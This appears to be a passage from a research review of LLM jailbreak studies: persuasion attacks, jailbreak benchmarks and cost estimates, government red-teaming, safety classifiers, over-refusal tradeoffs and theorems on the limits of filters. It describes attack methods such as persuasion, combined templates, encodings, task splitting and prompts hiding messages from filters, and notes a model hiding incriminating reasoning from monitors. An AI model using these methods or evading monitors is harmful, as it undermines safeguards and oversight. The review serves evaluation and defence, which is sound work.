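Putting a harmful request in verse or the past tense can make it look less harmful, but persuasion can work even when the request is stated openly. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Call Me A Jerk* that classic persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a stricter test on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making six regulated substances and, for each of seven persuasion techniques, compared a persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts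 to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for every technique on every model, although two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant.

The largest increase in compliance, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to answer an easier, related request first. This also puts a compliant answer into the conversation, so the effect may not be purely social. Without this technique, the average increase would have been about 12 points instead of 16. Appeals to a shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, while flattery raised it only from 19% to 26%.

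The starting rate is high partly because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes an effect easier to detect. The results don't show that persuasion would work as well on requests that models nearly always refuse. They also don't show how much reasoning helped, because the earlier study used both an easier request and an older model.

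Meincke and colleagues don't claim to know why persuasion works, but they suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and do favours for their own group, and that training on human ratings then rewards being agreeable. This explanation would make persuasion a case of conflicting goals. Mismatched generalisation seems a poorer fit, since polite requests and appeals to authority are common in training data.

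### Do all jailbreaks exploit the same weakness?

If every successful jailbreak left the same trace inside a model, a developer could detect jailbreaks by that trace, whatever their wording. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the internal activity of five open models (three to eight billion parameters) to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed.

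The probes were right about methods they had seen in training more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained the probes with one left out at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model with little safety training.

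Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different internal features. If so, a filter trained to recognize role-play jailbreaks may do little against encodings, and a fix based on the signs of role-play won't work against all jailbreaks. This is consistent with Sangfor's experience of having to retrain its classifier for each new technique.

However, these probes may have missed a common feature because they learned to recognise the attack methods themselves, much as Fomin's detectors learned to recognise datasets. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal. Both findings could be true if different kinds of prompt suppress the same final step. In that case, developers might do better to protect that step than to try to recognise every kind of prompt that suppresses it.

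Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change a model's internal activity. Shifting it in one direction nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and shifting it in the other reduced the rate about as much as additional safety training did. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour and aren't just correlated with it. But the test used 100 plain requests, so it doesn't show that the same shift would stop a disguised one.

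### Does better safety training carry over?

Some training does work against framings it didn't include. To make refusal depend less on the first words of a response, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. Attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%.

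That attack closely resembles the training examples, but the training also helped substantially against attacks it wasn't designed for. An attack that adds computer-generated strings to the request is a better test, because the examples didn't include such strings. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The success rate of attacks that vary the randomness settings fell even further, from 54.9% to 11.3% on the first set and from 84.3% to 1.0% on a third.

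The differences between companies are also encouraging. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the verse study were released before it appeared, so their developers can't have trained them on its poems. Yet these models gave unsafe answers less than 10% of the time on average. Wei and colleagues had included an attack called "poems" in 2023, so verse was not completely new, but it was hardly a standard part of safety testing.

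Among the newer models that Galisai and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the restyled requests, Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.6%, GPT-5.4 to 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2%. Neither Claude model gave an unsafe answer about weapons capable of mass harm, but the percentages suggest that this category had only about 45 prompts per model. We can't tell from comparisons between companies which training method made the difference, and filters outside the models may have contributed.

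Many researchers expect explicit reasoning about safety to generalise better, because a model that first works out what a request is for depends less on the request's wording. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it answers. The effect of the training was spread across the assessment and strongest near the decision, rather than concentrated in the first few words. This result shows where in the response the training has its effect, but not that it works on unfamiliar framings.

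Comparisons of related models give some evidence that reasoning helps. In the verse study, Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers to 64.7% of the poems, while its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, did so for 39.0%. In most cases, reasoning also made the template tested on 23 models less successful. But 39% is still a high failure rate, and the two Kimi models may differ in ways other than reasoning.

Reasoning can also reach the wrong conclusion. According to summaries of its reasoning, o1 identified that a question about the past might be harmful, but often answered it because it was historical. In the 2026 persuasion study, flattery raised compliance on average, even though models sometimes identified it in their reasoning. The role-confusion attack is possible only because models act on their own reasoning, which gives attackers something new to imitate.

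Ye and colleagues found that the three GPT-5 models resisted an attack the researchers had just invented far better than o4-mini did, even though the models had no chance to memorise it. This suggests that the researchers go too far in concluding that current defences mostly memorise known attacks.

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes starting safety training earlier, by adding regular reflection on safety to the pretraining text. This would address Wei and colleagues' complaint that safety examples cover a much narrower range than the rest of the training data. The paper still describes truly deep alignment as an unsolved problem.

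### The cost in harmless requests

A developer can always reduce jailbreaks by making a model refuse more, but the model may then refuse harmless requests too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this tradeoff when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful questions in the past tense. They used 394 rewordings of 50 harmful requests, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested the result on 50 other harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar subjects.

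| Share of refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Refusal carried over easily to new requests in the same tense. The smallest number of refusal examples in training stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Stopping the rest meant refusing roughly one in five harmless requests. Adding more refusal examples after that didn't improve safety and led to many more refusals of harmless requests.

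This trade-off isn't fixed, since the version of GPT-3.5 trained on 2% refusals did better than Llama-3 8B on both measures. Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the same harmless requests and still failed on 27% of the attacks. The ordinary conversations in the training mix were also general, rather than chosen to resemble the harmful questions. Harmless questions about history might have lessened the trade-off, as harmless role-play did for Sangfor's classifier.

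As in PatchBench, common measures of usefulness can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After Qi and colleagues added their recovery examples, the model's score on a test of ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that is weak evidence about whether the model refused more of these harmless requests.

The same problem affects the most encouraging results on verse and other literary styles, because those studies used only harmful requests. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some smaller models may refuse poems because they can't work out the request, or because they tend to refuse anything unusual. A model like that would score well on both tests but also refuse to help people with innocent poems.

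## How hard is it to find a universal jailbreak in today's models?

The difficulty depends heavily on the model, the subject and who is trying. In July 2026, researchers found universal jailbreaks in two leading models for less than $300 each and found none in two others. Yet British government testers had repeatedly broken one of the latter two before its launch, often within hours. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. These results can all be correct because the tests measured different things.

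### How FAR.AI built its attacks

The July comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The team started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and a few of its own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as the missing part of an invented document, and 21 add context or pressure, such as a persona or a claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text, and the remaining six are follow-up messages to send after the model's first answer.

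An attack combines one of the 23 carriers with any number of the additions, at most one disguise and at most one follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses).

The researchers treated public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks", and mostly adapted public prompts instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched widely circulated prompts. This is an assumption, since they don't report running the original prompts for comparison, but it fits the fact that OpenAI has blocked most of the well-known templates of 2023.

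FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. The attacks are harder than that suggests. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that almost none of the techniques works alone, so an attacker also has to know how to combine them.

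#### What counted as a universal jailbreak

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that didn't state an aim, and half made the harmful aim plain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks in stages. In each domain, it first tested every attack on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. The first stage was unlikely to eliminate a strong attack. By the binomial formula, an attack that works on 75% of requests would fail that stage less than 3% of the time.

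A language model scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the actual request, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An answer had to pass on all three.

When the researchers checked the judge against human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it sounds. If the judge missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Misses are probably less common for attacks that produce very detailed answers, but the published counts are still likely to be too low.

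### What the attacks found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, so the gap between companies predates the latest releases. Timm and colleagues attribute these results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at both companies.

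Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, and the expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model but had mostly left out techniques that don't help. Both sets did best on the same models and domains, which suggests that the expert was exploiting known weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

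An independent researcher had tried a single jailbreak template on 23 models, and Grok 4.5 resisted it almost completely. The researcher's strict scoring may explain part of the difference, but a model can evidently block one good jailbreak and still be vulnerable to hundreds of others.

Biology was an exception, since random search found no universal jailbreak in either of the weaker models and the expert's attacks found none in Grok 4.5. The same attacks had found ten biology jailbreaks in its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, the numbers stayed about the same or rose from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. The launch announcement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested is therefore wrong.

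Gleave thinks developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and because harmful and harmless requests are easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry. If so, the companies behind the two weaker models know how to make a domain harder to attack but haven't yet done so in other domains.

### How the cost estimates work

The figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are average costs per universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on random search against each model by the number they found. Multiplying each average by that number gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

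An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, so the researchers also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined someone who takes attacks from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors are tested on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. In outline, the calculation is

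expected cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one passes × correction for near-duplicates.

The correction is needed because ten successful attacks may be ten versions of one idea. A model with one weakness that ten attacks in the pool exploit is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
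|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

If no attack in the pool works, the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, the researchers assume that a pool of that size would contain three successes on average. This is about the highest average consistent with finding none, since the chance of seeing zero when three are expected is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. This assumption gives the lower bound of $14,200.

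That bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, because it reflects how much FAR.AI searched. A longer unsuccessful search would have raised it. It can't show which of the two stronger models is harder to break, or whether a universal jailbreak would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

The headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares Grok's simple average with this lower bound. When both figures come from the second method, the stronger models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok in the four domains where Grok failed, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The announcement's $24 figure for Grok's cyber domain also appears to be a simple average, since the second method gives $206.

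These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include using the models, but not the work of collecting and adapting 67 techniques or replacing banned accounts. When the researchers tried several other settings for the calculation, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### What fixed attacks leave out

FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance, including the follow-up messages, which stayed the same whatever the model answered. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt after each response and tries again. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across 1,500 attacks and hundreds of requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making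 progress.

This is a serious omission for the two models with no universal jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the published defences they examined looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to them. FAR.AI therefore presents its test as a minimum standard. The test can show that a model is vulnerable to known methods that other developers already block, but a model that passes may still be open to a more persistent attacker.

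#### Adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from insults to malware. An uncensored open model wrote the prompts for the adaptive and persuasion attacks. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

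| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops the most promising of several prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% (about half the subjects) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Franco concludes that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining weakness. Franco is probably right about the size of the gap, but adaptation may not explain all of it. About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, when the attacker had no refusal to learn from. Part of the advantage must come from writing a new prompt for each request instead of reusing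 a fixed template.

These results are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros. FAR.AI was looking for a single template that works across a domain, whereas Franco's attacker could write a different prompt for every request and still succeeded less than 9% of the time. Many of the requests also concerned subjects that developers guard less closely than weapons. In cybersecurity, the two attacks used on all three models succeeded 0.28% of the time on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% on Opus 4.8.

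A model can also have a low attack success rate because more prompts are blocked. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of these attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that returned text, tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Fable 5 therefore appeared more resistant to tree search than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it returned more empty responses, many of which may have been filter blocks.

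The success rate of persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, but some or all of that rise may come from the newer attacker model that wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for every kind of attack, yet Fable 5.1 was harder to break on child safety under tree search. But a better attacker could help persuasion most, because a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can recover from a poor first draft. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise is due to the attacker, but Franco hasn't done that yet.

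### How long expert testers take

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of trying to break leading models with the developers' cooperation. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's testing team, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort for certain kinds of request.

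That figure measures improvement in the best safeguards, not the average. On one model, Davies reported that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, Davies found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

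The team had still broken every model it had tested, and it continued to do so in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

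AISI then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed what AISI found in each one. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. By the launch on July 9, OpenAI had worked to fix each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

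FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, the following week and found no universal jailbreak. The fixes may have helped, but the difference in testers' access was probably more important. AISI could see the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that screens answers, and the filters' verdict on each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only that a request failed and has to guess why. Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to break the OpenAI and Anthropic models. AISI needed only hours, which is compatible with his estimate if inside information saves that much time, but nobody has published a test of the same people with and without it.

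The times also don't establish a steady trend. AISI took seven hours on one model in 2025 and six on GPT-5.5, but the first figure may cover a different subject. The testers also gain experience with each model, so a constant time can mean that the safeguards are improving too.

### What the extra layers contribute

Filters are the main difference between a model that an expert can break in minutes and one that takes hours. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and has a language model generate training examples from it. The resulting classifiers check what users send and what the model writes, and can stop an answer partway through.

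*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the classifiers. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the researchers built a more practical version. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Its low refusal rate is often quoted alongside the 3,000 hours of testing, which was done on the prototype.

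The 2026 version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This used 40 times less computation than running a full-sized classifier on every exchange. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and held up well in 1,700 hours of attacks. Attackers have found universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers, and Davies says AISI reported a number of attacks and helped Anthropic fix them.

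OpenAI has published an unusually clear comparison of the same jailbreak with and without filters. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks that test hacking skills. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak got past the model's own refusals with hardly any loss of ability.

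With the filters on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. The first drop shows how much the filters helped against an attack that had defeated the model's training. The drop to zero is weaker evidence because OpenAI made those fixes after studying that attack. On difficult test examples, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. Attackers would therefore have more gaps to find in cyber, where AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks.

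FAR.AI's data are also consistent with a strong effect from filters. When Timm and colleagues sent plain requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's service rejected at least 97% of biology requests before the model began to answer, and Grok's rejected at least 80%. Neither rejected any cyber or explosives requests at that stage. Random search failed in biology and succeeded in the other two domains. OpenAI's service rejected few chemistry and explosives requests in advance, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks in those domains, so screening of the answers or the model's own training must have stopped them. Grok's service rejected 39% of chemistry requests in advance, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break.

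#### Changes since September 2026

OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may favour Astra. OpenAI says attacker models wrote a similar set of fixed prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected.

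OpenAI tried to allow for this in two ways. Half of the fixed prompts were written by an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training. OpenAI also ran adaptive attacks over several turns, again using attackers kept out of training, and Astra did better than earlier models on those too. This is good evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI tested the model without its filters and didn't measure how long an expert would take to find a universal jailbreak, so the results can't be compared with AISI's hours.

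Astra may also make one of the most promising filters less reliable. Gleave's first choice of defence is to make a model reason before it answers and monitor that reasoning, because even a jailbroken model usually writes down the harmful thing it is about to do. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI was mainly concerned with models that misbehave on their own, but a jailbreak that also told the model what to leave out of its reasoning might work better on a model with that skill.

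#### The cost to other users

FAR.AI's comparison includes no harmless requests, so it can't show how often the safeguards behind Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's good results also block legitimate use. Anthropic's service rejected all 360 plain harmful requests, across all five domains, before Fable 5 began to answer, but the same filters also catch harmless requests. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the service treated the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some legitimate users.

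A wide margin is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, because few people need the blocked biology answers. Gleave points out in The Cognitive Revolution that writing malware can closely resemble writing an ordinary part of an operating system, and that companies earn much of their revenue from programming tools.

Despite this, Gleave now thinks that defenders can gain an advantage over attackers, after a decade of doubting that the problem could be solved. To be useful for a serious attack, a jailbroken model has to interpret the harmful aim correctly and keep complying through thousands of words without triggering a monitor. Davies was less optimistic in December 2025, expecting dedicated attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improved. AISI's results on GPT-5.6 support Davies's view for now, at least in cybersecurity. Its testers got the model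 to complete a long harmful task of this kind with the monitors running, although they could see much more of the defences than a criminal could.

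## Could refusal training be made reliable for every possible wording?

Reliable refusal training would have to make a model refuse every harmful request, however someone words it. The model would also have to answer ordinary requests, because nobody would use one that refused everything. Testing can't settle whether this is possible, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible wordings. Since 2023, several groups have proved theorems that rule out perfect safeguards under certain assumptions, but these theorems don't show how much work it takes to find a jailbreak in a given commercial model.

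### When training makes bad behaviour rare but not impossible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself, without any filters. They treat it as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. A scoring rule rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some kind of behaviour. Three quantities describe the mixture:

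- *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes it small but leaves it above zero.
- *β* measures how different the two parts are. Each sentence from the ill-behaved part is, on average, at least *e*^*β* times as probable under that part as under the other (strictly, the average is over logarithms).
- *γ* is a negative number. The ill-behaved part's average score is never above *γ*, whatever the prompt.

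Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any margin *ε* above zero. The prompt needs about this many sentences:

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4).

The proof relies on the way a prompt changes the weights of the two parts. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the ill-behaved part = *α*/(1 − *α*) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt),

where P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts would write that prompt. If the attacker uses text typical of the ill-behaved part, the last fraction grows by a factor of about *e*^*β* with every sentence. However small *α* is, enough sentences will outweigh it.

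Suppose *α* is one in a billion and *β* is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part by about 148. Those odds are roughly one to two after four sentences and about 72 to one after five. Making *α* another thousand times smaller would require less than a sentence and a half more. Generating 100 answers and showing only the best-behaved one would require less than one more sentence.

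The theorem says that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour whose probability is above zero, provided that the ill-behaved part of the model stays ill behaved after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest however long the text gets. People often leave out these two conditions when they summarise it. Training a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start, as Qi and colleagues did, might make the ill-behaved part less persistent, but nobody has shown that it removes that persistence.

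Nobody has isolated such a part in a real model either. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. When they prompted the ordinary chat model with text sampled from this copy, it began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. But they tested disagreeable and anti-immigrant statements, and producing those is very different from giving accurate weapons instructions. The prompts were also examples of bad behaviour, so an input filter might have caught them.

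Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that if training lowers the probability of harmful answers without bringing it to zero, a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times will let some harmful answers through. In one of their tests, a filter picked the least risky-looking of several answers from a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters. The share of picked answers that were harmful fell from 24% with one answer to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64.

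Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero, though the rate was still falling at the end. They also used a keyword rule to decide which answers were harmful. A filter that could reject all 64 answers, instead of having to choose one, would not have this floor. The study is weak evidence for a permanent limit, and the researchers themselves say it doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

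### Why there is no general test for harm

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against relying on a filter to catch any harmful answers that training can't remove.

The argument begins with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that rules out any algorithm that can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary computer program has a given behaviour. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To judge whether that program is harmful, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Language models can write programs, so no filter can judge all their possible outputs correctly.

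Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. But they point to antivirus software as evidence that judging programs is still hard in practice.

Their next argument does cover answers of limited length. Suppose a user can tell a model to encode its answer, and the filter sees only the encoded version. Any permitted text could then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that had to block every text that might carry forbidden content for some user would have to block all text.

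The argument's weak point is the word "might". A code that turned a short greeting into full instructions for a weapon would have to contain the instructions, so a user who had the code wouldn't need the model. Practical codes are general-purpose and usually produce odd-looking text, which a filter can block without decoding. A filter that also reads the prompt may detect the user asking for a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to filters that read both sides of a conversation, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

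The most practical of the three arguments is that a harmful task can be split into harmless-looking parts. A malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, without any single answer breaking a rule. In the extreme case, a model that can give only two different answers could still leak any text, one binary digit per answer.

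That extreme case is possible in theory but impractical. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 binary digits at eight per character. The attacker would need a separate conversation for each digit, and an account that held 24,000 of them would be easy to notice. Splitting a task into a few large parts takes far fewer conversations, but then the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. The model saves time for someone who knows this, but it may not supply the expertise they lack.

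*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, concludes that evaluators should measure how much a set of answers helps someone infer dangerous information, instead of judging each answer alone. It also warns that defences against such inference will make models less useful to innocent users. Refusing every harmful request would not stop this kind of attack, because the user never makes a request the model has been trained to refuse.

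#### What "undecidable" leaves open

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state the limit more exactly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. For a model that can produce every possible finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. An algorithm can check a text for phrases on a fixed list, but none can decide for every program whether it would do harm when run.

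If no algorithm can judge every possible wording correctly, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could list them and add the right verdicts as exceptions. The corrected filter would then judge every wording correctly, which contradicts the assumption.

Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, since they might all involve programs millions of lines long that nobody will ever request. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, and that exact filtering is possible when outputs have a maximum length. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a compatible result for models with a finite number of states.

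The mathematical impossibility disappears when outputs are bounded, because a developer could in principle use a table listing every possible answer. But such a table would be impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of just 100 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Exact control is more realistic for some AI agents. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action before it happens, and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as deleting files. Such a monitor doesn't help with a chatbot's written answer, because the harm comes from what a person does after reading it.

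### When a filter has less computing power than the model

Developers want filters to be small and fast because they have to run on every conversation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that this can make filters ineffective. Its main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

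The standard version asks the solver to square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number *n*. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime factors of *n* and can use a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The attack then works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a program that writes innocent prompts. Like any text generator, it makes random choices between words.
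2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, locks the key in a puzzle, and uses the resulting digits in place of the random choices. The prompt reads like any other innocent one.
3. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. Without the solution, it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

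The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts vary enough for a message to be hidden in them, and that the filter has much less time to run than the model. Cryptographers find the first assumption reasonable, and the other two fit many commercial systems.

But the theorem also requires a model that looks for hidden messages in ordinary prose and obeys them. Ball and colleagues constructed one in theory and concede that its behaviour is contrived. They show that such models can exist, not that every model is like this. A normal model would need an instruction to decode the text, and a filter could detect that instruction.

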